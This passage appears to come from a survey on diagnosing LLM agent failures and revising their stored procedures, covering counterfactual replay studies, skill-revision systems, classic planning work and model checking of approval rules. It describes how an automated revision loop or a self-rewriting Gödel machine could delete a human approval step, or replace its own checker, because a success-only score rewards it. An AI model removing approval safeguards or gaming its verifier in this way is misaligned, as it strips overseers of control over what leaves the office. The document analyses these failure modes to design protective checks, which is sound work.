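Some models draw the wrong conclusion even when they have enough evidence. *RoboDx* (2026) let Anthropic's Opus choose tests to run on faulty robot software and then name the fault from a catalogue. In 46 of its 52 wrong answers, the tests it had chosen were enough to single out the true fault, and 37 of the 52 contradicted something the model had observed. A program that applied exact inference to the same test results would have been right 94% of the time. This favours having the model choose the tests and a conventional program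 rule out explanations. But the catalogue always contained the true fault, and an office can't count on having one that complete.

Knowing which step failed is also of limited use without knowing why. *BenchTrace* (2026) examined whether agents that reflected on a failure avoided it later. Agents that identified the failure, its location and its cause did significantly better. Agents that got the location right were, if anything, less likely to avoid the failure, perhaps because a correct location with a wrong explanation leads to a bad repair. Many failures have no useful location. In a study of mathematical reasoning, *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a false equation in only 32.9% of failed attempts, and in about half of those it was the first step, so roughly 16% of failures had a correct beginning to preserve. Giving the model a diagnosis before it tried again raised its recovery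 rate only from 15.1% to 18.5%. Stored procedures should be easier to diagnose than free-form reasoning because their steps have stated purposes, but an agent can still do badly throughout a task without making one decisive mistake.

### Changing one step and running it again

Reading a trace can suggest what caused a failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label on a finished trace can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanies failure. In an earlier study they cite, missing or faulty checks were a common label for failure but were also frequent in successful runs.

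Counterfactual replay tests whether a step caused a failure by restoring everything to its state just before that step, changing the step, and letting the agent continue. If the agent now succeeds, and wouldn't have succeeded without the change, the step made a difference.

Canale and Soulis turned this into a test for models. They built a simulated office for an online shop, in which agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, and collected 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps each. A model reads the whole run, chooses one step, and supplies one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five times. It also continues five times after repeating its original action at the same step, as a placebo. The score is

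causal repair = (success rate after the replacement) − (success rate after the placebo).

In one run, the agent issued refunds for late deliveries but failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43. For most of them, the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five under the placebo, which gives a score of 80 points. Two other models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order it needed. The agent then succeeded three times in five, compared with none under the placebo, for a score of 60. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and scored −60, because the agent then failed every time but would have succeeded three times in five without the change. So a change at either step 34 or step 43 could fix the run, but a plausible change at step 42 made failure more likely.

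Across all 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 63. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and the lowest-scoring model 32.3, though Anthropic's models ran below their highest reasoning setting. No difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, a shortcut that works on annotated sets, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1, so the shortcut doesn't work here.

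These results are more encouraging than the 22.6% from *VERSE*, but the tasks differ. A model can score well in *ReplayRCA* by finding any action that rescues the run, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this needn't be the earliest cause. In the weekly report, deleting "contact" immediately before sending would rescue this week's file, but the agent would repeat its mistake in step 2 next week unless someone changed the procedure. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, and told the models that each run had failed.

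Knowing that a run failed can help a model correct it. In a second test, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the failing runs was 14.5 points lower than when it diagnosed them afterwards, while three other models showed no significant difference. A good diagnosis score therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will notice a problem in time.

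Other systems use replay to improve a diagnosis. *DoVer* (2025) tests each proposed cause by changing a plan or message at the suspected point and resuming the run. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) changes individual steps to find the ones that caused the failure, and turns the results into minimal repairs that can also serve as training data. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faulty step, replays the run with a patch designed for that diagnosis, and uses any change in the outcome as evidence for its final diagnosis. On four sets of traces, it located errors more accurately than the alternatives tested with the same model, with the largest gains on traces of tool use.

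Some methods avoid a rerun by using a model to predict what would have happened. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a model to judge whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. If several corrections would have worked, fixed rules give priority to the step that introduced the error over those that passed it on. This is a sensible way to choose between steps 2 and 3 of the weekly report, but a model that misreads the trace may also mispredict the result of a rerun.

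### When a rerun isn't a fair test

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an agent may succeed on a second attempt by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, a placebo that repeated the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for those successes. Repeating the run several times reduces the noise but takes more compute. Testing every step of an average run in that study, with ten continuations per step, would take 660 continuations. In practice, a model or a failed postcondition has to narrow down which steps to test.

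A single diagnosis can be unstable. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same failures twice, it chose the same step both times in 74% of cases. Its average score hardly changed, but the score for an individual failure changed by an average of 21 points. An office diagnosing one rejected report can't average out that variation over many failures.

The restored state may also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's simulated environment, in which tools failed at random, at 24 points. They then restored it and compared the rest of the run with the original. With a 5% failure rate, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and with a 20% failure rate it differed in 20, even though the saved data matched exactly. The snapshots had left out the current position of the random-number generator. Restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing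 only those copies would have missed the problem. Saving the generator's position removed all the differences. The mismatches never changed the final result in this test, and a fixed program made the decisions in place of a language model, so it isn't clear how much such errors affect diagnosis in practice. Exact replay may be impossible for a model on a company's servers, in which case the office would have to compare success rates over many runs.

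Some actions can't be undone. The office can restore last week's table and the agent's notes, but it can't take back a file the partner has already seen, and it shouldn't send ten more versions to find out which ones the partner rejects. It has to run the test on a copy of the system with a stand-in for the partner. If the stand-in rejects any file containing personal data, removing "contact" will make the report succeed, and step 2 will appear to be the cause. Removing "contact" will also work if the stand-in rejects any file with an extra column. The result depends on what someone assumed about the partner when building the stand-in, so it can't show why the real partner objected.

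*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence can't distinguish between the plausible causes. It also keeps a model's proposed diagnosis separate from the one a person signs. For the weekly report, the reviser would record that "contact" is the likely trigger and that the reason for the rejection is unknown, and someone could then ask the partner.

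## Writing the revised procedure

Suppose the partner replies that it rejected the file because the "contact" column contained people's phone numbers. The office now has to delete "contact" from the copy and send it again to correct this week's report, and write a new version of step 2 to correct future ones. Neither change removes the phone numbers from the file the partner already has.

### Repairing the current run

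After a failure, the agent usually finishes the job by continuing from its own history, which contains the mistake. One could replace the faulty step in that history with a correct one so that the agent doesn't copy its error.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two ways to handle an agent's error in simulated planning tasks. The researchers collected 319 points at which an agent had just stored a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. Two other models then took over, with the wrong value still in place. When a truthful note described the error and gave the correct value, these models got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have stored the correct value,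 the models got 44% right, compared with 50% when they saw the original history.

Both edits gave the models the same correct value. The rewritten history may have led them to treat the error as already fixed, but the note also differed in position and apparent author.

In a second experiment, the agent wrote to a database, and the researchers varied whether the write took effect and whether the receipt reported success. A success receipt cut the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28% when the write hadn't taken effect, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had.

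The reporting agent's history should therefore still show that it sent the phone numbers. A note could add that the partner still has the file, that someone should ask the partner to delete it, and that a corrected copy still needs to be sent.

### Kinds of edit

A few operations cover most changes to a stored procedure.

| Operation | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a guard | Stop if the table has an unfamiliar column | The agent stops for harmless changes |
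| Reorder | Ask for approval after formatting the file, not before | A step runs before its precondition holds |
| Split | Write separate procedures for internal and outside reports | The agent picks the wrong one |
| Merge | Combine the procedures for two partners | A difference that mattered disappears |
| Generalise | Replace a list of columns with "any personal data" | The new wording is harder to check |
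| Delete | Remove a step that seems useless | The step was a safeguard |

*SkillMAS* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits which failures can lead to an edit. It is a system of several language-model agents that divide the work among themselves and revise their skills between rounds of tasks. For each failed run it studies, the system names the main cause, checks whether the trace points to that cause alone, and looks for a suitable repair. It can add a guard, reorder steps, split a skill, or narrow the conditions under which an agent retrieves the skill. It edits a skill only if the trace points to a single cause and one of these four repairs fits. Pan and colleagues call such failures "locally diagnosable". Other failures lead to no edit, or go to a separate process that can change how the agents divide the work.

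Under this rule, the reviser would have left the weekly procedure unchanged until the partner replied, because the cause was still unclear. The reply rules out every cause except step 2 removing too few columns.

SkillMAS also limits how quickly skills change. It edits each group of related skills at most once per round and keeps new or heavily rewritten skills in a holding pool until later runs provide enough evidence about them.

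The system initially solved 102 of 134 simulated household tasks and eventually solved 126. When Pan and colleagues gave the final skills to the original team of agents, it solved 92, fewer than with its original skills. The final team with the original skills solved 67. Better skills can therefore lower performance if nothing else changes, perhaps because a larger library gives the agents more ways to choose badly. The experiments didn't include a version without the diagnosis rule, so they don't measure how much that rule contributed.

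### Patching by type of bug

Matching repairs to kinds of failure is an old idea. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes HACKER, a program that stacked toy blocks and kept a library of procedures indexed by the type of problem each one solved. If none applied, HACKER wrote a new one from general knowledge of blocks and programming. It could then generalise the new procedure and add it to the library.

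HACKER's first drafts often contained bugs. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, C is on top of A, and the goal is to put A on B. The simplest procedure moves A, which fails because C is in the way. HACKER works back from the error, classifies it as an unsatisfied prerequisite, and adds a step that clears the top of a block before moving it. The patch applies to any block, so the program shouldn't fail in this way again.

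HACKER patches another type of bug by reversing the order of two goals. Suppose all three blocks are on the table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If HACKER puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B. It detects that preparing for one goal has undone the other, so it puts B on C first.

Reordering the goals doesn't always work. If C starts on top of A, HACKER will undo some of its own work whichever goal it completes first. The shortest solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. The first and third moves serve the goal of putting A on B, while the second serves the goal of putting B on C. This case, which became known as the Sussman anomaly, shows the limit of a fixed set of patches, since no reordering of whole goals produces the right plan.

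HACKER started from an error that occurred while a procedure was running, but no step of the report produced an error in the week of the rejection. Ira Goldstein's MYCROFT, another program of the 1970s, started from a description of the intended result. It repaired drawing programs by comparing the picture a program drew with the description of that picture, then changing the program to remove the differences. A reviser that worked this way would need someone to describe the file the partner expects.

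### Giving an old procedure a new goal

REM could make much larger changes, because its task-method-knowledge models recorded what each part of an agent was for. Murdock and Goel (2008), in *Meta-case-based reasoning*, present REM as a way for agents to improve themselves through self-understanding. It could revise a procedure after a failure or write one for a task that had no method yet.

It had four ways to do so:

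- adapt the method for a related task, using the model
- repair a method, using the model and the trace of a run
- send the agent's basic actions to Graphplan, a general planning program, and turn the resulting plan into a reusable method
- try out actions and learn which ones work, using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each choice from the rewards that follow it.

The last two make little use of the model. REM falls back on them when it has no similar task stored, and both become slow as problems grow.

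In *Model-Based Reflection for Agent Evolution*, Murdock (2000) tested the first approach on ADDAM, a program that planned how to take devices apart by adapting old disassembly plans. REM had to turn ADDAM into a program that put devices together. REM's inputs were ADDAM itself, a model of how ADDAM worked, a description of the device, the fact that assembly is the inverse of disassembly, and definitions that paired basic actions with their opposites, such as screwing and unscrewing.

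REM used the model to find parts of ADDAM that it might need to reverse:

1. When ADDAM adds an action to a plan, add the opposite action.
2. When ADDAM puts the actions in order, reverse the order.
3. When ADDAM takes the next action from the plan, perform the opposite action.

If ADDAM reversed the actions both when writing the plan and when carrying it out, the two reversals would cancel out and the program would go back to unscrewing things. The model wasn't detailed enough for REM to detect this conflict, and Murdock says that even with a better model, proving it could often take too long. REM therefore left the choice open, ran the modified program, and used Q-learning to find a combination that worked. This was a much smaller problem than learning assembly from scratch, because REM only had to choose among a few versions of ADDAM, while Q-learning on its own had to choose among all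 possible actions at every step.

The test was to assemble a roof from one to seven boards. Each new board blocked access to the earlier screws, so only one order worked. Murdock compared REM's full approach with Graphplan alone and with Q-learning alone, and published the times only as a logarithmic graph. As the number of boards increased, the times for both alternatives grew by several orders of magnitude, while REM's stayed fairly steady. Graphplan eventually stopped without a solution, apparently because of a memory problem.

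The comparison put Q-learning at a disadvantage. Each method solved each roof problem only once, so Q-learning alone could not use what it had learned and was in effect choosing at random. It did better when Murdock repeated the problems, but REM still scaled better. REM also started with far more knowledge than its competitors, including a complete program for taking devices apart. The results support using that knowledge where it exists, but producing it took people a good deal of work.

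REM was slower than Graphplan on an easier roof design, in which new boards didn't block the earlier screws, because transforming ADDAM took longer than planning the roof from scratch.

The method also depends on actions having opposites. An agent can screw a board back on, but the reporting agent couldn't reverse step 2 to recover the names from a file it had sent, because the file no longer contains them. Murdock lists other limits. The model is of little help if a program has no clear internal structure, and REM could represent what should be true before and after a task much better than requirements such as speed. REM could make only the kinds of change for which someone had written an adaptation strategy.

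### Is editing easier than starting again?

REM's results suggest that adapting an old procedure is quicker when a problem is complicated. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, asked whether anyone could prove this in general. They studied a simple kind of planning, in which a plan is a sequence of actions, and each action has preconditions and makes certain conditions true or false. Their version of the editing problem is:

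> Given a new problem, an old plan that solved a different problem, and a number k, is there a plan that solves the new problem and keeps at least k steps of the old plan?

They compared this with the problem of finding any plan at all, and proved several results.

- In general, both problems are PSPACE-complete. This is a class of very hard problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method, so having an old plan gives no guaranteed saving.
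- For some restricted kinds of planning, finding a new plan is easy, but editing an old one is NP-complete. NP-complete problems also have no known efficient general method, although a program can check a proposed answer quickly.
- Editing can still be harder than planning when the starting situation is unchanged and the new goal differs from the old one in only one condition.

Editing an old plan can be harder than planning from scratch because the new plan has to work and also keep enough of the old steps. Nebel and Koehler also showed that finding the best old plan to adapt can be very hard if the program has to work out which objects in the old problem correspond to those in the new one.

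These worst-case results don't mean that editing is usually slow. Several experiments found that reusing plans took less time than planning afresh, and later theoretical work identified conditions under which reuse is provably efficient. The practical systems also weren't solving the hard version of the problem, because they reused whatever parts of the old plan were helpful without trying to keep as many as possible. The theorems also apply to single sequences of actions. In a task network, editing one method can change many plans, and the theorems don't establish how hard that kind of repair is.

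If the office insists on the smallest possible edit, it should do so because a colleague can review one changed line quickly and people who rely on the other steps don't have to relearn them, rather than to save computer time. Nebel and Koehler likewise recommend keeping as many steps as possible only when preserving the old plan matters for its own sake. But small edits may make the reviser's job harder.

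### Language models as revisers

A language model can attempt edits that nobody has written a strategy for. *K2-Agent* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that operates phone apps from screenshots. A large model plans each task from a written procedure, and a smaller one performs the taps and swipes. The large model writes the first version of the procedure after seeing one demonstration. When a run fails, the large model explains the failure, finds the first step whose result differed from the procedure's prediction, and edits the text there. It can add, delete or update an instruction, or highlight one that is already correct.

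One of the failures that Wu and colleagues mention is that the agent didn't find a "Rename" button. An invented procedure that starts from this failure might go through three versions:

```
Version 1, from the demonstration
  1. Tap the file.
  2. Tap "Rename".
  3. Replace the old name with the new one.

After the agent fails to find "Rename", the system writes version 2 of the procedure. It updates the first step, so the agent now presses and holds the file, and adds a second step in which the agent opens the menu in the top corner. The last two steps are unchanged. The agent taps "Rename" and replaces the old name with the new one.

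Version 3, after the agent types the new name after the old one
  1. Press and hold the file.
  2. Open the menu in the top corner.
  3. Tap "Rename".
  4. Replace the old name with the new one.
     IMPORTANT: clear the old name first.         [highlighted]
```

The second version corrects a false description of the app. The last edit rewords a correct instruction that the agent didn't follow, to try to get the agent to follow it.

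K2-Agent completed 76.1% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard test of phone agents. That result reflects both the edits and the training of the smaller model, which followed every three rounds of revision. The method of finding faults can miss the step that caused a failure, because it picks the step where the first unexpected result appeared. For the rejected report, it would have picked the sending step instead of step 2.

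*SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a more elaborate loop for improving a skill file that a language model has written.

1. **Run.** An agent attempts a task with the current skill, and a verifier tests the result.
2. **Diagnose.** The system records what the verifier requires, which checks failed and why, and which checks passed and should keep passing. If the evidence doesn't suggest a fault in the skill, the system leaves it alone.
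3. **Retrieve repair principles.** The researchers wrote seven general principles in advance. Each contains a trigger, a repair and a warning against edits that are too specific. For example, if a tool fails and the skill offers no alternative, the reviser should add one short fallback. The reviser may apply up to three principles at a time.
4. **Edit.** A model rewrites the skill and records the evidence for each change. It must also specify what the agent should now do differently and what observable result that should produce.
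5. **Rerun.** The agent attempts the same task with the new version.
6. **Keep the best.** The loop stops after a pass or after three revisions, and the system keeps the version with the highest score, which may be the original.

In one task, an agent had to speed up a shopping website without breaking it. With the first version of the skill, the checkout took 916 milliseconds, over the limit of 800, though the site's other features still worked. The diagnosis was that the skill's advice was overconfident and included no alternative if it wasn't enough. The agent passed with a revised version that required it to measure what was slow, make the smallest suitable change, rerun the speed test, and then check that everything else still worked.

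The main test used 86 tasks from SkillsBench, whose creators had found that skills that models write for themselves don't reliably help. GPT-5.5 both wrote the skills and performed the tasks.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No skill | 31 (36.05%) |
| Skill written once by a standard tool | 34 (39.53%) |
| SkillRevise's first draft | 35 (40.70%) |
| Up to one revision | 47 (54.65%) |
| Up to three revisions | 53 (61.63%) |

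Four other models also solved more tasks with revised skills than without any. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, solved 55 of 206 tasks across three sets without skills and 100 with revised ones. The gains were less consistent on work in large software projects, where Opus solved 32 of 70 tasks without a skill and 31 with a revised one.

### Would extra attempts have been enough?

An agent with three revisions has up to four chances to pass each task, while an agent without a skill has one, so some of the improvement could come from the extra attempts. One could test this by running the first draft up to four times without changing it and counting the tasks on which it passed at least once, but *SKILLREVISE* doesn't report such a test.

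In the closest control, a model rewrites the skill three times using the verifier's feedback, but without the diagnosis, the principles or the rest of the system. This control solved 33 tasks, two fewer than the first draft. It had as many revisions as the full system, but only its third rewrite counted, so a task that an earlier version had passed could still appear as a failure.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The first draft failed on 51 tasks, and the revisions rescued 18 of them. If each of those tasks had the same chance p of passing on a rerun with the unchanged skill, three reruns would rescue, on average,

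51 × (1 − (1 − p)³)

tasks. This equals 18 when p is about 0.135, so a 13.5% chance of success per rerun would be enough to produce the entire gain. If the chance varied between tasks, the average would have to be somewhat higher. Nobody has measured it for these tasks, but it isn't implausibly high. The placebo reruns by Canale and Soulis succeeded 27.7% of the time, though on different tasks.

The study's other comparisons also suggest that results vary between runs. A version of the system without the diagnosis stage solved 28 tasks, even though it started from the same first drafts, which had solved 35, and was supposed to keep the best version it found. If those drafts had passed the same tasks again, the total couldn't have fallen below 35, so either results vary by several tasks from run to run or the researchers scored this version differently.

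The repair principles may not have added much. When a model rewrote the skills freely, with the rest of the loop unchanged, it solved 52 tasks, one fewer than the full system. But the system solved only 45 when the researchers removed the principles and kept the structured editing. The researchers credit the structured method mainly with making edits easier to trace to their evidence. That is useful to an overseer even if it doesn't improve the success rate.

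Tests on other models give better evidence that the revised text helps. The researchers took 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved and gave its finished skills to four other models. Opus 4.7 solved 16 of the tasks without any skills and 33 with these. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 14 to 27, Qwen3.6-Plus from 6 to 11, and Kimi K2.6 from 16 to 19. Further revision can't explain these gains, because the skills were not changed for the new models. But the comparison was with no skill at all, so some of the benefit may have come from the first drafts. The tasks were also the same ones on which GPT-5.5 had refined the skills.

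In a few cases, the best revision would have been to delete the skill. One task was to find the filler words in a video. The agent succeeded without a skill but failed with the first draft and every revision, because the skill committed it to a fragile way of locating the words. SkillRevise couldn't delete the skill because it always had to return some version of it.

### Two revisions of the weekly report

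Suppose the office's reviser has two failures to work on. One is the rejected file. The other is that in some weeks nobody answers the approval request within an hour, so step 3 times out and the report is never sent. The reviser proposes a separate change for each.

```
Revision A, after the rejected file
  2. Test every column for personal data, and remove any
     column that contains it.
     Postcondition: no column in the copy contains personal data.
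  (Steps 1, 3 and 4 stay the same.)

Revision B, after the timeouts
  1. Fetch the table.
  2. Remove the columns "name" and "email".
  3. Send.
     Precondition: the copy is in its final form.
```

Revision A generalises step 2. It would have removed the phone numbers, and it should also work for columns nobody has anticipated. However, a simple program can check for a column called "email", while deciding what counts as personal data takes judgement. An email address is easy to recognise from its form, but a job title may identify someone if only one person in the region holds that job. A cautious test might also remove figures the partner needs.

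Revision B deletes the approval step. It also has to change the precondition for sending, which would otherwise require an approval that no step produces. The diagnosis behind the revision is accurate, since the timeouts do happen at the approval step. But deleting a step isn't one of the four local repairs in SkillMAS. The closest permitted edit would be a guard, such as asking the deputy for approval when the manager hasn't answered within an hour.

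A loop like SkillRevise's could easily accept B. It scores a revised skill S on a task T with

U(S, T) = αΔ_success + βgΔ_efficiency + γΔ_transfer − λC_interference.

The first three terms measure improvements in success, efficiency and performance on related tasks, while the last subtracts any harm to other tasks. The Greek letters set how much each term counts, and g is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it didn't, so a skill gets no credit for failing quickly. Suppose the office's verifier checks only whether the partner accepts the file. If nobody answers the request, the old procedure fails and B succeeds. In an ordinary week both succeed, but B is faster. B would therefore score higher than the old procedure, even though nobody would see the file before it left the office. The loop's list of behaviour to preserve wouldn't protect the approval either, because it contains only things the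 verifier checks.

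## Checking a revision against rules it must keep

The office can protect the approval step from changes like revision B by writing the requirement as a rule, keeping it outside the procedure, and having a program check each revision against it before the agent uses the new version. These checks don't touch real files, so a bad revision can't send anything while the office is examining it. They work best on the strict forms, so someone has to compile a skill file into a program first.

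### Syntax, types and preconditions

The checks that take the least work are the mechanical ones a compiler does, such as whether every tool exists and whether the types match. If revision A called a nonexistent tool for finding personal data, these checks would catch the mistake. Revision B passes because it uses only existing steps.

A stronger check tests whether each step's preconditions will hold when the agent reaches it. The program starts with a list of facts that are true at the beginning, such as that the database is reachable, and goes through the steps in order. At each step, it checks that the preconditions are on the list, adds the postconditions, and removes any facts the step makes false. On the weekly report, it stops at step 3 because the procedure still doesn't record which step puts the copy in its final form. Once somebody adds that postcondition to step 2, revision A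 passes.

Revision B passes too, because the reviser also changed the precondition for sending. The revised procedure is consistent with itself but has lost its safeguard, so the office needs to store the rule outside the procedure.

This check takes a single pass for a fixed list of steps, but it is harder for task networks. Gregor Behnke, Daniel Höller and Susanne Biundo proved in 2015 that deciding whether a network's methods could have produced a given sequence of steps is NP-complete. Confirming that a plan follows from the approved methods can therefore take a very long time, unless the planner supplies a record of the methods it used.

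### Running the rest of the library

A revision can work well and still break other procedures. Suppose the office's procedures share a piece of code that lists the columns of a table, and the reviser renames that code while writing revision A. The weekly report will run, but the procedure for monthly invoices may crash.

*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a system, OCM, that guards against this. An OCM agent keeps two collections of Python code. One defines the objects in its environment and how they behave, and the other contains procedures that must use those definitions. For example, after learning to make pink terracotta in a Minecraft-like crafting game, the agent wrote an object definition containing the recipe and a procedure that uses that definition to find missing or misplaced ingredients.

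After each task, a language model proposes changes to the object definitions and the stored procedures. The system compiles the new definitions and runs every procedure against them, including those the model didn't change. If one fails, the system returns the error to the model, which has up to three attempts to fix it. The system saves the update only if everything runs.

On 117 crafting tasks, the agent succeeded 49.6% of the time with this check (about 58 tasks) and 39.3% without it (about 46). Chance may explain part of this gap. An ordinary agent that stored nothing between tasks succeeded 41.0% of the time, so storing unchecked code seems to have been no better than storing none.

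The paper states that this check doesn't prove the code correct. If the shared code for listing columns started skipping hidden ones, every procedure in the office would still run, but some would send the wrong data. Revision B would also pass the check, since no other procedure depends on the weekly report's approval step. Some of OCM's procedures include small tests, such as confirming that a crafting grid with an extra item fails. These catch more mistakes, but the same model wrote both the code and the tests.

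### Following every path

For model checking, which searches every state that a procedure can reach, people write the rules in temporal logic. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two common ones, which *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) uses to describe the behaviour of a driving agent, are □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The office's rule is

□ (send(c) → approved(c)).

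This means that at every moment of every possible run, if the agent sends copy c, a person has approved c.

The checker also needs a model of what can happen at each step. The database may be up or down, and a colleague may approve the file, refuse it or not answer. Nobody can list in advance which columns revision A's test for personal data will miss, so the model has to include both the case where the test succeeds and the case where it misses something. These outcomes give seven paths through revision A and two through revision B.

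| Revision | What happens | Paths | File sent? | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The database is down | 1 | No | No |
| A | The test finds all personal data, and a colleague approves | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A | The test misses a column, and a colleague approves | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A | A colleague refuses, whatever the test found | 2 | No | No |
| A | Nobody answers, whatever the test found | 2 | No | No |
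| B | The database is down | 1 | No | No |
| B | The database is up | 1 | Yes | No |

The checker rejects revision B because the only path that sends anything breaks the rule. It returns that path (fetch, remove, send) as a counterexample, which the reviser can use in its next attempt. A guard that asks the deputy after an hour without an answer would add paths to the procedure, but every path that sends a file would still include an approval.

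Revision A passes because both paths that send a file include an approval. On one path, though, the file still contains a phone number that the test missed and the colleague overlooked. The rule permits this because it covers only approval. If the office added a second rule, that the agent never sends personal data, A would fail because of that path. A could then pass only if the office removed the path from the model by assuming that the test never misses anything. But the office wants to find out how accurate the test is, and that takes trials on real columns.

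A procedure that never sends anything also satisfies "never send without approval", so a reviser could pass the check by deleting the last step. To prevent this, the office needs a rule that requires progress, such as □ (approved(c) → ◇ send(c)), which means that the agent eventually sends every copy that a person approves.

These models are tiny, with 13 reachable states for revision A and 5 for revision B, but the number grows quickly when several things happen at once. If the agent prepared five such reports for different partners at the same time, each could be in any of 13 states, giving 13⁵, or 371,293, combinations. Adding 20 independent yes-or-no facts could multiply any total by about a million. People who use model checkers therefore leave out whatever they believe doesn't affect the rule, though they can be wrong.

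Some model checkers also work with probabilities. Suppose a new column with personal data appears in 10% of weeks, the test misses 5% of those columns, and a colleague overlooks half of the ones it misses. The chance of sending personal data in a given week is then

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025,

or about once in 400 weeks. A checker can do this calculation over far more paths than a person could, but it can't tell whether the 5% is right. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes using such a checker, called PRISM, while the agent works. The agent's program is translated into a probabilistic model beforehand, and the agent then queries the model to compare the likely consequences of its options before choosing one.

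### Checking real agent programs

Researchers have applied model checking to BDI agents for years. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses the MCAPL framework, which can check programs in many BDI languages if they have an interpreter written in Java. Its checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), extends a tool that analyses every possible execution of a Java program.

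AJPF checks the agent's actual program, whereas ordinary model checking examines a description of the system, which may contain mistakes. If the agent's surroundings are also simulated in Java, AJPF can check both together. However, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) notes that the method requires determining all the program's executions. This is feasible for a set of plan rules but not for everything a language model might write, so a checker has to treat the language model's answer as unknown, as with the personal-data test in revision A.

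*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes using AJPF to check the decision-making module of a robot that inspects a series of locations. The module consists of plan rules in Gwendolen, a BDI language, and has a contract stating what it guarantees to the rest of the robot. The researchers turned those guarantees into formulas and checked the module's program against them. The same method could work for the weekly report, with the approval rule as one clause of the contract.

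The formulas in AJPF can refer to what an agent believes, and those beliefs can be false. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of a robot that will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this formula while standing somewhere else. In the office, an agent proven to send only files it believes a person has approved could still misread "looks fine so far" as an approval. The same paper suggests translating formulas into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can confirm that the verified properties are the ones they wanted.

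Self-revision makes all this harder, because a proof covers only the program the checker examined. If an agent replaces a plan because one of its actions has stopped working, someone has to run the checker again on the new program. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) proposes extending Gwendolen to support agents that adapt and can still be verified. One obstacle it describes is that BDI languages have only basic support for actions that take time. For such actions, Gwendolen suspends the agent's intention until it can continue. For the weekly report, a checker would have to account for what else can happen during the hour the agent waits for approval.

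### How a revision can pass and still do harm

For instance, the model of revision A left out the possibility that someone might change the copy after a colleague has approved it. If the model includes such a change, the colleague can approve one version and the agent can send another, because step 4 requires only that an approval exists. Revision A then breaks the rule, even though its text is the same. The office could fix the procedure by having step 4 compare the file with the approved version, but only if someone thinks to include late changes in the model.

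Rules can also be missing. If a reviser added a step that uploads each approved file to a public archive, the new procedure would still keep the approval rule. The checker would reject it only if someone had written a rule about where files may go. Staff tend to leave such rules unwritten because nobody in the office would think of breaking them.

Even with complete rules and an accurate model, the result of a check holds only if the executor follows the procedure, and language-model agents often don't. A checker could prove that no path through a well-written skill file sends an unapproved file, and the agent might still send one. A proof about a compiled program gives a stronger guarantee because the agent can't skip the program's steps.

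### A system that rewrites its own checker

So far the checker has stayed the same while the procedures changed. A system that could also rewrite its checker might replace it with one that approves everything. An office can forbid changes to the checker through its rules about who may edit what, but some researchers have asked whether a system could safely make such changes on its own.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a design that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and its utility, which is the quantity it should maximise. A typical choice is the expected sum of all future rewards r, given the machine's state s and its environment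 Env:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where T is the end of the machine's life.

The machine then works as follows.

1. It carries on with its task while the searcher generates candidate rewrites together with possible proofs. The instructions for building proofs don't allow an incorrect theorem into one.
2. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would lead to higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
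3. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace anything, including the searcher.

If the machine keeps its current program, it continues searching for rewrites. A proof that a rewrite is better than keeping the program therefore also shows that making it now is better than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching.

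That guarantee depends on how utility is defined. If the office defined it as the number of files the partner accepts, a Gödel machine might well prove that revision B, which deletes the approval step, is an improvement, because colleagues sometimes fail to answer. The proof would be valid, and the machine would then delete the step.

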